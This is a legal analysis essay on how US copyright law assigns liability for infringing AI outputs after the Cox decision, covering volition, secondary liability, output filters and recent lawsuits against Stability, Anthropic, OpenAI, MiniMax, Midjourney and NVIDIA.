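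The comparison to a creative tool works best when the user asks for a protected character by name. Someone who types "elsa and anna from frozen" has chosen what to copy, so *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) likens the provider in that case to a copy shop. The user also knows what the picture is for. If fair use depends on whether Elsa will appear on a T-shirt or in a satire, it makes some sense to treat the user, who made that decision, as the one who acted.

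A recent computer-access ruling points the same way. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered Perplexity's AI browser, which can carry out tasks on Amazon's website, and treated the user, not Perplexity, as the person who accessed the site. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* compares this ruling with *Netcom* and suggests that Aereo lost because it had built its whole system around retransmitting broadcasts. On that reading, a general assistant is safer than a service built to produce cartoon characters.

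### The provider as the maker of the picture

A generator supplies content that users of other tools have to supply themselves. A photocopier customer brings the book, and Netcom's user supplied the text that Netcom's computers copied. Someone drawing Elsa in a paint program has to supply her face, braid and gown. When someone types "Elsa" into a generator, the model supplies those details, which it learned from pictures that the developer chose to train it on.

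In *Elektra Records v. Gem Electronic Distributors* (1973), a record shop rented recordings to customers, sold them blank tape and let them use a copying machine on the premises. The customers made the copies, but the shop supplied both the music and the machine, and it obviously knew what the tape was for. The federal court in Brooklyn held that a business in this position could be liable. An image generator resembles the shop because the provider supplies the original. The case does not establish that the provider is a direct infringer, though, because it is usually treated as a secondary liability case. Today the record companies could not rely on the shop's knowledge alone. They would have to argue that renting records beside a tape copier was a service tailored to infringement. That argument would probably succeed, but it would be much harder to make against a general assistant.

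The copy-shop comparison is weakest when the user never asked for the character. *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrial Causation in AI-Generated Outputs* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2023) contrasts a prompt for "Mickey Mouse" with one for "a cartoon mouse" that produces Mickey. It is hard to call the user the cause of the copying in the second case. Yet if the user is the direct infringer, innocence is no defense. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) points out that users have no reliable general way to tell whether an output infringes. A rule that always blames the user therefore puts the loss on the person least able to prevent it.

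Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, argues that the infringing act can come before the prompt. Perplexity collected the articles, stored them in an index and built software to write answers from them. Each step was a deliberate decision, even if no employee chose a particular article when a user asked about it. Garhart, a lawyer, expects the no-volition defense to fail on a motion to dismiss and is unsure how it will fare after that.

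Another argument starts from a comparison the U.S. Copyright Office made when considering who owns AI pictures. The Office likened a person who writes a prompt to someone who hires an artist and gives general instructions. The National Law Review article argues that a user who controls too little of the picture to be its author may also control too little to be its copier. This is not fully convincing, because a person can copy a work without being its author, as when photocopying a novel.

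Courts do not have to choose a single maker. Copyhype's critique faults the button test for assuming that only one party can cause a copy. It would have courts apply proximate cause, the ordinary tort principle under which several parties can be responsible for the same harm. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) also treats volition as a form of proximate cause, and considers how a provider's precautions might affect the analysis. If Gemini refuses "Elsa" and a user gets her anyway by describing her feature by feature, the user looks much more like the cause of the copy. A filter could be evidence that the provider controls its output, but in *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), the Fourth Circuit held that a real estate website did not become a direct infringer by screening the photographs its users uploaded.

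### What Cox leaves untouched

Direct infringement requires no knowledge or intent, so *Cox* offers no defense to it. In the earlier example, an image service receives 100 notices about Elsa and adds no filter. The service is not contributorily liable if its users made the pictures, but if the service made them, it is directly liable from the first picture, even before any notice, unless fair use or another exception applies. Disney could also use the notices as evidence that later infringement was willful and claim higher statutory damages. A provider worried about direct liability therefore has reason to filter characters even if their owners have never sent it a notice.

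Courts developed the volition requirement when copyright owners could still fall back on secondary liability. The judge in *Netcom* could reject the direct claim knowing that the owners still had a contributory one. Scalia likewise explained the requirement as a way to sort claims into the correct category, not to excuse defendants. After *Cox*, the contributory claim in *Netcom* would probably fail too, because it rested on knowledge and a failure to act. Copyhype's critique concludes that courts should therefore reconsider direct liability. A good objection is that the Supreme Court limited contributory infringement to protect companies that lack bad intent, and judges would undo that protection if they relabeled the same companies as direct infringers, for whom intent is irrelevant.

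Tushnet's *IPSC Breakout Session 1 Copyright Secondary Liability* reports that the law professor Pamela Samuelson, at a conference in August 2026, predicted pressure on both volitional conduct and vicarious liability. Copyright owners can also plead in the alternative. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* describes how the studios suing the image service Midjourney allege that it makes the copies itself, and add secondary claims in case a jury decides that the users do.

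*Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes instead to treat the AI system itself as the infringer, as a fictitious legal person, and to judge everyone else under secondary liability. This would spare from liability a user who asked for a generic love song and received something close to a Taylor Swift hit. The proposal was meant to allow a more nuanced judgment of the humans involved, but *Cox* has removed much of the nuance from contributory liability, so quite possibly nobody would pay damages.

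### Control, profit and the flat fee

Vicarious liability depends on supervision and direct profit. In the older cases, a landlord who collects a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is not liable for the tenant's infringement, but a department store that takes a share of sales from a record counter run by someone else is liable if the counter sells pirated records, even if the store knows nothing about them.

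A hosted generator will usually satisfy the supervision element of vicarious liability, because the provider can refuse a request or close an account. The financial benefit element is harder to satisfy. In 2024, the Fourth Circuit reversed the jury's vicarious verdict against Cox because Cox had received no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and the court found no evidence that they chose Cox or bought faster connections in order to infringe.

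How this reasoning applies to a generator depends on what the provider sells:

- **Flat subscriptions.** A user who pays $20 a month and makes 50 pictures of Elsa brings in no more than one who makes none. The provider is close to Cox's position unless the owner can show that protected characters attract subscribers.
- **Credits.** If each picture costs 4 cents, 1,000 pictures of Elsa bring in $40. The income rises with infringement, as the department store's did. The provider can answer that it charges the same for a picture of a teapot and that users barred from drawing Elsa would spend their credits on something else.
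- **Advertising.** More use means more advertisements, whether or not the use is lawful. An owner would have to connect the audience to the infringing pictures, as the music industry could with Napster.
- **Free accounts.** These bring in nothing directly, but an owner can argue that they lead people to paid plans.

One court has applied the test to an AI company that charges by use. Music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it earns money each time a user asks its Claude models for their lyrics and again each time Claude produces them, and that the lyrics help draw customers. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), a Northern District of California judge found these allegations sufficient. Anthropic had contested only the financial element, not its ability to supervise. Because a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations at that stage, the order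 does not establish that Anthropic profited from infringement. It also does not bind other courts. It does show that an AI provider can find it harder than Cox did to separate its income from what its users make.

Adding a filter can also produce evidence of whether a provider profited from infringement. In *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), the Ninth Circuit rejected a vicarious claim against the internet provider AOL because there was no evidence that it had gained subscribers through infringement or lost them by blocking it. If an image service blocks Disney characters and thousands of subscribers cancel that week, Disney has a good argument that the characters had been a draw. If hardly anyone cancels, the provider has a good answer to claims about the period before the block.

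Vicarious liability may also become narrower. *Grokster* described a vicarious infringer as one who profits from infringement while "declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it". In another talk that Tushnet summarized, the law professor Michael Carroll noted that profit means more than financial interest, and that a company can hardly decline to stop something it doesn't know about. If courts read the wording that way, an online service might be liable only after a specific notice. Letters from studios would then regain some of the legal force that *Cox* took away.

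### One character made in four ways

Suppose a user makes a picture of Elsa, sells it on T-shirts, and has no fair use defense. None of the companies involved has encouraged such pictures. The user is a direct infringer at least for copying the picture onto the shirts and selling them, whoever made the original picture.

| How the user makes the picture | Could the company be the direct infringer? | Is the company secondarily liable? | What would a filter change? |
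|---|---|---|---|
| Brush tool in a paint program | No | Very unlikely | Almost nothing in law |
| Generative feature in the paint program, run on the company's servers | Possibly, for the parts the model drew | Vicarious claim possible, especially with credits | Would reduce the risk, but could block lawful editing |
| Hosted generator | Possibly, and most plausibly if the prompt did not name Elsa | Vicarious claim possible | Would reduce both risks |
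| Open-weight model on the user's computer | Unlikely for the picture | Very unlikely | Little, because the user can remove it |

When someone draws with a digital brush, the user draws every line and the company that makes the brush has no part in choosing them. If the company's software inspected each drawing and refused to save pictures of Elsa, it would protect Disney, but the company would gain almost nothing and would annoy its customers.

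A generative feature in a creative tool is a harder case because the user and the model both contribute. If the user paints Elsa by hand and asks the feature for a snowy background, the infringing part is the user's own work. If the user selects an empty area and types "Elsa", the company is in nearly the same position as the provider of a hosted generator. A filter that examines the whole canvas would refuse both requests, and would also refuse an artist Disney had hired to draw her. A filter that examines only the prompt would allow the background.

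The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's numerical weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer doesn't see the prompt, can't close an account and earns nothing from the picture, so it looks more like Sony than any hosted provider does. Its main exposure is through inducement, for example if it advertised the model with pictures of Elsa. An owner might also argue that the weights themselves contain copies of protected pictures, which would make publishing them direct infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) disputes this, relying partly on *Netcom*. It argues that extraction experiments show only that someone could obtain an infringing copy from a model with additional deliberate effort.

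Another business that puts the same open-weight model on a website and sells credits takes on the hosted provider's risks. The law thus gives developers some reason to release a model and keep no control over it, even though filters work best on hosted services.

### Should the Betamax rule cover generators?

Some lawyers think it already does. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, argues that *Cox* extends Sony's protection to services with continuing relationships. He concludes that AI developers are unlikely to face contributory liability for pictures of copyrighted characters unless they designed or marketed the system for that purpose. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* reaches much the same conclusion by comparing AI platforms to the video recorder. The policy argument is the one behind the 1984 decision,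 that film studios should not control a technology they did not invent.

This is a persuasive reading of contributory liability after *Cox*. But to give generators all the protection a camera maker has, courts would also have to treat the user as the maker of every picture and read the profit requirement strictly. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), written shortly before *Cox*, argues against going that far. Internet providers mostly carry or store what users send, and Sony sold no films with the Betamax, while AI companies design the models that generate the material and can remove protected works from the training data.

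Another approach would replace the staple-article rule with a product-liability test. In 2007, the law professors Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed asking whether a reasonable alternative design was feasible when the company made the product, and whether it would have reduced harm more than it reduced the product's usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the available changes to the Betamax would have hurt lawful users and done little for the studios. The Seventh Circuit had already moved in this direction in 2003, when it held in a case against the file-sharing service Aimster that a service with substantial infringing uses must show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly.

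A court applying this test could also look at a generative AI provider's procedures, such as whether it tests its filters against evasion and cuts off repeat infringers. Suppose that each year a narrow filter would prevent $500,000 of harm, cost $50,000 to run and block lawful pictures worth $200,000 to users. The provider would be at fault for not using it. If a broader filter prevented another $50,000 of harm but blocked a further $300,000 of lawful pictures, the provider would not be at fault for leaving it out. The court would weigh overblocking against the harm prevented, which it does not do under the present rules on direct or vicarious liability.

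Judges would have to measure these quantities for technology that changes within months and that companies keep secret. Justice Breyer defended the Betamax rule in *Grokster* because it spares them such work. The test could also discourage research on filters, since each improvement might become the standard that every provider has to meet. Under *Cox*, missing precautions are neither inducement nor proof that a service is tailored to infringement, which leaves courts little room to adopt the test for contributory infringement. Congress would have to write it into the statute.

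## How secondary claims against AI companies have fared

Since 2023, artists, publishers, newspapers and film studios have added secondary claims to their lawsuits against AI companies. Before *Cox*, judges in California and New York let several of these claims go forward because the copyright owners alleged that the company knew its users were infringing. After *Cox*, many of those owners withdrew their claims. Others now base their claims on what the companies themselves promoted or supplied.

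All the rulings described here came before trial, and most came at the pleading stage, before either side has to prove anything. When a defendant asks the judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes that the owner's specific factual allegations are true and decides whether they would plausibly amount to infringement. If they would, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. The defendant can later ask for summary judgment, which it wins if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

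### Stable Diffusion and the word "recreate"

The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued over Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released as a free download. Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed most of the case in October 2023 but let the artists amend their complaint. The amended complaint added a claim that Stability had induced infringement by distributing the model.

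The artists argued this in two ways. They said that the model contains copies of their pictures, so anyone who downloads it copies them. They also said that Stability encouraged people to make infringing pictures with it. As evidence, they cited a remark by Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Stability answered that the single word "recreate" did not show an intent to promote infringement, and that people could use the model lawfully.

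Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the inducement claim against Stability go forward in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (August 2024). He distinguished the Betamax case because the artists alleged that Stability had built its model largely on copyrighted works, and that the model necessarily drew on protected parts of them. He found it plausible that Stability had created the model "to facilitate that infringement by design". Stability argued that any copying was a glitch, and Orrick left that dispute for later. The inducement claim also survived against Runway, which had distributed an earlier version of the model, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Andersen v. Stability* (2024).

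Mostaque's remark is weak evidence of inducement. It can't be literally true, because a two-gigabyte file has less than half a byte for each of the five billion training images, though researchers had reproduced some of them from the model. Mostaque was also describing what the file could do, whereas StreamCast in *Grokster* had advertised to people who wanted to copy music. Orrick's inference from the model's design is also weaker after *Cox*, under which design alone proves intent only if the service has no substantial lawful use. Stability maintained that the artists did not dispute that its model had such uses.

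Output filters played no part in the ruling. If the model does contain copies, downloading it is the infringement, and filtering the images it later generates would not prevent that.

### Anthropic's lyrics filters as evidence

Filters mattered much more in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. Concord, Universal and six other publishers alleged that Claude reproduced their lyrics when asked, and requested an order to stop this while the case continued. Anthropic already had lyric filters, which the parties called guardrails. Before the judge ruled on the request, the company formally agreed to keep them in place for its current models and products.

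That agreement helped Anthropic. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that Judge Eumi Lee treated it as resolving the part of the request that concerned Claude's output. The publishers still wanted an order against using lyrics for training, which she refused in March 2025. Their evidence of reputational harm came mainly from Claude's answers, which the agreement had already addressed.

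The next day, Lee dismissed the publishers' contributory and vicarious claims. Secondary liability required a user who had infringed, and the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. At the hearing, they appeared to concede that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts in their examples. Lee did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement. Infringement by real users is hard for a copyright owner to show because the provider holds the records of what they typed. The owner sees only the answers that its own staff can obtain, and an effective filter makes even those harder to get.

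Lee gave the publishers a chance to amend, and in October 2025 she let the new version go forward. On the contributory claim, Anthropic disputed only whether it had known of specific infringements. The publishers offered five reasons to think so, and Lee needed just one, which was the filters. The Northern District of California order lists four allegations about them:

- Anthropic adopted filters after it detected specific cases in which Claude had produced the publishers' lyrics.
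- To improve the filters, it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including answers that copied lyrics.
- Whenever a prompt for the lyrics triggered a filter, Anthropic received a notice.
- It studied how users tried to get around the filters, and cases in which the filters had failed.

Lee inferred from these allegations that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements, the stricter of the standards that courts in the Ninth Circuit have considered. Anthropic replied that the allegations were "not true". Lee answered that she had to accept them for now and that the company could dispute them later.

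Lee treated the filters as evidence that Anthropic knew of infringement, but the allegations don't all support that inference equally well. When a filter stops a request, no lyrics come out, so the company learns only of a failed attempt. Only the filter's failures involve infringement, and a company usually learns about those by looking for them.

Under a test that requires actual knowledge, a copyright owner could more easily plead a claim against a company that filters its model's outputs and reviews what gets through than against one that does neither. Suppose users ask each company's model for protected lyrics 10,000 times. The first company's filter stops 9,900 of the requests, and its reviewers later find 60 of the 100 answers that got through, so the company has a record of 60 specific infringements. The second company delivers lyrics all 10,000 times, but if it never examines its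 logs, it may not know of a single case.

While the *Amazon* test applied, a provider that learned of infringement and added no filter could be liable for failing to take simple measures, but adding a filter produced records showing that the provider had learned of infringement. Those records could be enough to get a copyright owner past the pleading stage, as they were in Anthropic's case. A filter was still worth having, because the test required both knowledge and a failure to act, and a filter is good evidence of action.

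A provider could reduce this risk by keeping fewer records or not studying its filter's failures. That would make the filter worse, and courts in the Ninth Circuit treated willful blindness as knowledge. The provider could also broaden the filter until almost nothing got through, leaving few failures to record. Copyright law did not penalize refusing lawful requests, so providers had a reason to overblock.

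*Cox* mostly eliminated this problem for contributory claims, but a copyright owner can still cite the same records as evidence that direct infringement was willful.

### "Reason to investigate" in New York

The New York Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), a nonprofit newsroom, sued OpenAI and Microsoft mainly for direct infringement. They also claimed contributory infringement in case a court found that users, not the companies, had made the infringing copies of articles.

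The news organizations said that OpenAI and Microsoft had helped users infringe by training models on the articles, using training techniques to determine what the models would output, and building models that could deliver copies. A provider also determines what a model will output when it trains the model to refuse. Under this claim, control over the output therefore counted as help to infringers, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not contest that part of the claim.

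The defendants argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that users infringed, or that the defendants knew of any infringement. OpenAI said that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times replied that it had only typed the first few words or sentences of its own articles, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*.

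The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the news organizations' claim proceed in April 2025. Judge Sidney Stein relied on more than 100 pages of examples attached to the Times's complaint and on its allegation that the press had widely reported infringement by users. He thought the examples and press reports made it reasonable to expect that discovery would turn up users who had infringed. Less than two weeks earlier, Lee had dismissed a similar claim in California because the publishers could not point to any such users.

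The two courts also applied different rules on knowledge. In the Second Circuit, a company needed only "reason to know" of infringement. The news organizations alleged that the Times had told OpenAI and Microsoft about infringement, and that people at OpenAI had disagreed internally about copyright. If that was true, Stein wrote, the companies at least had reason to investigate and uncover infringement by users.

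Under this rule, a provider gained nothing by not examining its own records. A company in California that never examined them could deny actual knowledge unless the copyright owner proved willful blindness, but in New York the press reports and the Times's complaints would still have given it reason to look. The New York rule probably creates a better incentive, since a provider that studied its filter's failures would add little to what the court already expected it to know.

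OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that their models, like the Betamax, had substantial lawful uses. Stein answered that the companies had a continuing relationship with their users, and that Sony had not built its recorder out of the studios' programs. He found OpenAI closer to the Kalem Company, which had supplied the infringing film itself. That comparison is less useful to copyright owners after *Cox*, and the Times had not alleged that OpenAI promoted infringement by ChatGPT's users or built the service specifically for that purpose.

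In December 2025, Stein let a similar claim by Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, go forward for the same reasons, repeating that a copyright owner need not show that the company knew of specific infringements (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). On a separate claim, OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained copies from ChatGPT. Stein answered that if they could get copies, other people plausibly had too.

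### The first rulings after Cox

Six days after the *Cox* decision, a federal judge in California let a contributory claim go forward against X, formerly Twitter. Michael Grecco Productions, a photographer's company, had sent X more than 100 notices asking it to take down copies of his photographs, and alleged that X did nothing. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while X had received notice of specific works and allegedly ignored it.

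*Grecco v. Twitter* is not about AI, but it closely resembles the earlier example of a service that receives 100 notices about Elsa. If other judges follow it, a provider that ignores a studio's letters would be in X's position, while one that adds even an imperfect filter would be closer to Cox's. The ruling would then restore much of the incentive to filter that *Cox* removed.

However, the footnote is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. Ignoring notices neither induces infringement nor proves that a service is tailored to it, and the Court treated Cox's own efforts against infringement only as evidence against inducement. A better ground for the result might be that X, unlike Cox, stored the infringing copies on its own servers. A generative provider does not do this before a user asks for a picture.

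In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued the chipmaker NVIDIA over software that its customers use to train language models. The software included scripts that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The authors alleged that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books, taken from websites known as shadow libraries. NVIDIA compared its software as a whole to Cox's internet service. In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar looked at the scripts alone and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.

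This choice probably decided the outcome, since NVIDIA's software as a whole plainly has lawful uses. It also suggests an answer to a question *Cox* left open, whether courts should judge a single feature, such as an option for making cartoon characters, apart from the rest of a service. NVIDIA can still reasonably argue that the scripts have lawful uses too, because the Pile also included Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and training on books may be fair use in some circumstances. An output filter would not have helped NVIDIA, because the alleged infringement took place when customers copied the dataset.

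AI companies also began to cite *Cox* against claims that they were liable for their users' infringement. Robertson (2026), in *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, reported that Nanonoble, a Singapore company, cited it in April. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued both Nanonoble and MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, over the video generator Hailuo AI. Nanonoble also argued that U.S. copyright law did not reach the training of its models because it took place outside the United States, according to *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

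Judge Stanley Blumenfeld denied the companies' motions on May 22, 2026. *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that he found both the direct and the secondary claims plausible. The studios had alleged much more than knowledge of infringement. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, they alleged that MiniMax's own promotional material included generated clips of their characters, and that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". If the studios can prove this, MiniMax's conduct was close to what Kalem did with *Ben-Hur*. A filter would not change what the advertisements showed, but a company that blocked Spider-Man while promoting its service could more easily deny that it wanted people to make videos of him.

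Nanonoble then filed counterclaims against the studios. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, it argues that Hailuo's terms of use require the studios to cover its losses if they win. This presumably depends on the studios having accepted those terms when they tested the service. If a court agreed, a copyright owner who gathered evidence by using a generator might end up paying its own damages.

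*Cox* has also affected how copyright owners must plead inducement. In *Eight Mile Style v. Meta*, a dispute over music on Meta's platforms, the court dismissed a separate inducement claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v. Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026), the court relied on *Cox* to recognize only two kinds of secondary liability, contributory and vicarious infringement, and treated inducement as one way to prove a contributory claim. The difference is mostly a matter of labels, but Andersen and the other artists had pleaded inducement as a separate claim.

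### The claims owners gave up

By June 2026, the music publishers had dropped their secondary claims against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. The court therefore never decided whether the evidence supported what Lee had inferred from Anthropic's filters.

OpenAI asked Judge Stein to rule that *Cox* had ended the Times's contributory claim against it. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), the newspaper gave up its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. The Daily News, CIR and Ziff Davis gave up their contributory claims too.

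The Times tried to replace part of what it had lost with a different claim, that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe in training and had supplied it with tools tailored to infringement. The Times redacted most of the supporting details from the public version of its filing, but it argued that the main purpose of certain services was "to download copyrighted works" for training. It said it needed no further discovery.

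In August 2026, Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add a new contributory infringement claim. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes his conclusion that they had not shown good cause for the change. He reasoned that copyright owners could already plead inducement and tailored services before *Cox*, and that the plaintiffs had chosen not to. Adding these theories so late would also have meant reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent. He did not decide whether Microsoft had induced infringement, so an owner who pleads the same facts in time could still succeed.

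The judge dismissed with prejudice the news organizations' claims about infringement by users, so they can't bring them again. He also dismissed with prejudice Ziff Davis's claims about OpenAI's older models. Ziff Davis may bring back its claims about newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, because the court had put those on hold, but it would need a theory of liability that *Cox* allows.

A group of book authors kept their contributory claim against Microsoft, which in September asked Stein to dismiss it. They had alleged that Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built a "bespoke" supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models. Microsoft (2026) replied that it had tailored the computer to training, not to infringement. The authors had themselves said that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or public-domain books, which it could have done on the same machine. Microsoft also pointed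 out that they had never alleged that it urged OpenAI to infringe.

Microsoft has the stronger argument, because a supercomputer is much more like Cox's internet connection than like a script that fetches one particular dataset. But as in NVIDIA's case, the dispute is about help with training, so output filters are irrelevant to it.

### Midjourney's motion

In June 2025, Disney and Universal became the first major Hollywood studios to sue a generative AI company when they sued the image service Midjourney. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives one of the studios' examples, the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. later filed its own case, and the court joined the two.

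In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt for judgment on the contributory claim. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), it argued that neither studio had alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires. The studios answered that Midjourney misreads *Cox*, which still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney replied in late August that the studios had relied partly on the conduct of third parties, for which it was not responsible. According to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026), it also argued that nothing they alleged amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

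The studios have also argued that Midjourney already blocks other kinds of content, such as violence and nudity, and could block their characters in the same way. Under the *Amazon* test, this would have been a strong argument, because a company that filters nudity can hardly claim it is unable to filter. After *Cox*, it can only support other evidence of intent. The argument is more useful for vicarious liability, where it helps show that the company could supervise its users.

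Midjourney could answer that blocking nudity and blocking protected characters are different tasks. Nudity is a single category that a classifier can learn from examples, whereas protected characters number in the thousands and a picture of one may be lawful in a satire. This is a fair point about accuracy but a less convincing one about cost, because a list of famous names costs little to maintain, and Gemini's refusals of Disney characters suggest that a large service can block them without much difficulty.

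Under this argument, any filter that a company adds for reasons unrelated to copyright also gives copyright owners some evidence that the company could have filtered their works.

The studios' direct claim remains whatever the judge decides about the contributory claim. The case was still in discovery in late September, when a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure for handing over training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers.

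### What a surviving claim proves

The rulings since *Cox* sort the owners' theories fairly clearly, though each comes from a single trial judge and binds no other court.

| Theory | Ruling after *Cox* | What the owners alleged | Would an output filter have helped the defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting infringing uses | *Disney v. MiniMax*, May 2026: claim continues | Promotional clips and sponsored tutorials with studio characters | Somewhat, as evidence that it did not want infringement |
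| Supplying a tool with no lawful use | *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, May 2026: claim continues | Scripts that fetch a dataset containing pirated books | No, because the copying took place before training |
| Ignoring specific notices | *Grecco v. Twitter*, March 2026: claim continues | No response to more than 100 notices | Probably, if it had removed the photographs |
| Knowing of infringement and materially contributing to it | *In re OpenAI*, August 2026: claim dismissed | Users obtained articles from ChatGPT | It no longer needs one to defeat this claim |

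The table omits vicarious claims because the ruling with the closest analysis of one, Lee's October 2025 order, came before *Cox*, and the publishers later dropped the claim.

A decision to let a claim continue is little evidence that the copyright owner would win. MiniMax may prove that somebody else made the tutorials. The scripts in NVIDIA's software may have lawful uses. Anthropic might have shown that its filters never recorded what the publishers said they did. By contrast, Judge Stein dismissed the claims about ChatGPT's users because of a rule of law, so better evidence would not have changed the result.

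A claim can affect a provider's behavior even if the owner would eventually lose, because discovery is expensive and can expose internal messages and training data. Providers may filter partly to avoid discovery. However, secondary claims probably added little to this pressure, since in most of these cases the owners also had direct claims that would have led to discovery anyway.

Discovery also produces evidence that courts don't have when they rule at the pleading stage. In the artists' case against Stability, Midjourney and other companies, the schedule reported to the court in *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025) set summary judgment for November 4, 2026, and trial for April 5, 2027. At summary judgment, the artists need documents or testimony about what Stability intended, and examples of pictures that its model reproduced, because they can no longer rely on the inference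 that the company designed the model to copy.

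## Other legal reasons to filter

Since *Cox*, a provider that ignores infringement by its users faces little risk from a contributory claim. Providers still have reasons to filter, because *Cox* does not excuse the copies a developer makes when it trains a model and does not apply outside the United States.

### How a filter helps to defend training

Developers copy books, articles, songs and pictures to train models, often without permission. In the United States, they defend this copying as fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. An output filter doesn't reduce the amount a developer copied, but it can change how a court views every factor except the nature of the work. A model that reproduces a novel on request serves the same purpose as the novel,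 gives the public much of its text and may replace a sale.

The best precedent for this argument predates generative AI. Google scanned more than 20 million library books and let people search them, but it displayed only short snippets. It also withheld part of every page, and one whole page in ten, from all search results. After long efforts, the plaintiffs' researchers could recover no more than 16 percent of a book. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Google's copying of whole books was fair use, partly because the public could see so little of each one.

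In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied similar reasoning to language models. In the first case, authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. Anthropic had used software to filter both what users typed and what Claude returned, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

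In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the model was fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative" and noted that Anthropic's software kept infringing material from users, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. On the third fair use factor, he considered how much of the books became accessible to the public, as the Second Circuit had done, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). On the fourth, he found that training had put neither exact copies nor "infringing knockoffs" before the public, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Alsup added that the case would have been different if Claude's outputs had infringed.

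Nobody tested the filter in that case, because the authors did not dispute that it worked. In the second case, Meta had trained its Llama models on books from shadow libraries, then trained them further not to recite their training data. According to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Legal Newsline reported that the experts had used "adversarial" prompts, designed to make the model recite.

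Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he thought a filter could address only part of the case against training. According to Publishers Weekly, he described three ways in which authors might prove market harm. The first was regurgitation, which Llama's limits had largely prevented. The second was the loss of fees for licensing books as training data, which he rejected as circular because such fees are owed only if the training is not fair use. The third was "market dilution", in which a model floods the market with new books that compete with existing ones without copying them. Chhabria thought this argument was the strongest, but the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence for it. A filter against copying doesn't prevent dilution, since a competing romance novel may contain no sentences from other books.

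The 50-word result also applies only to those plaintiffs' books. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model had memorized much of the first Harry Potter novel. An author whose books are copied online as widely as that one might have given Chhabria very different evidence.

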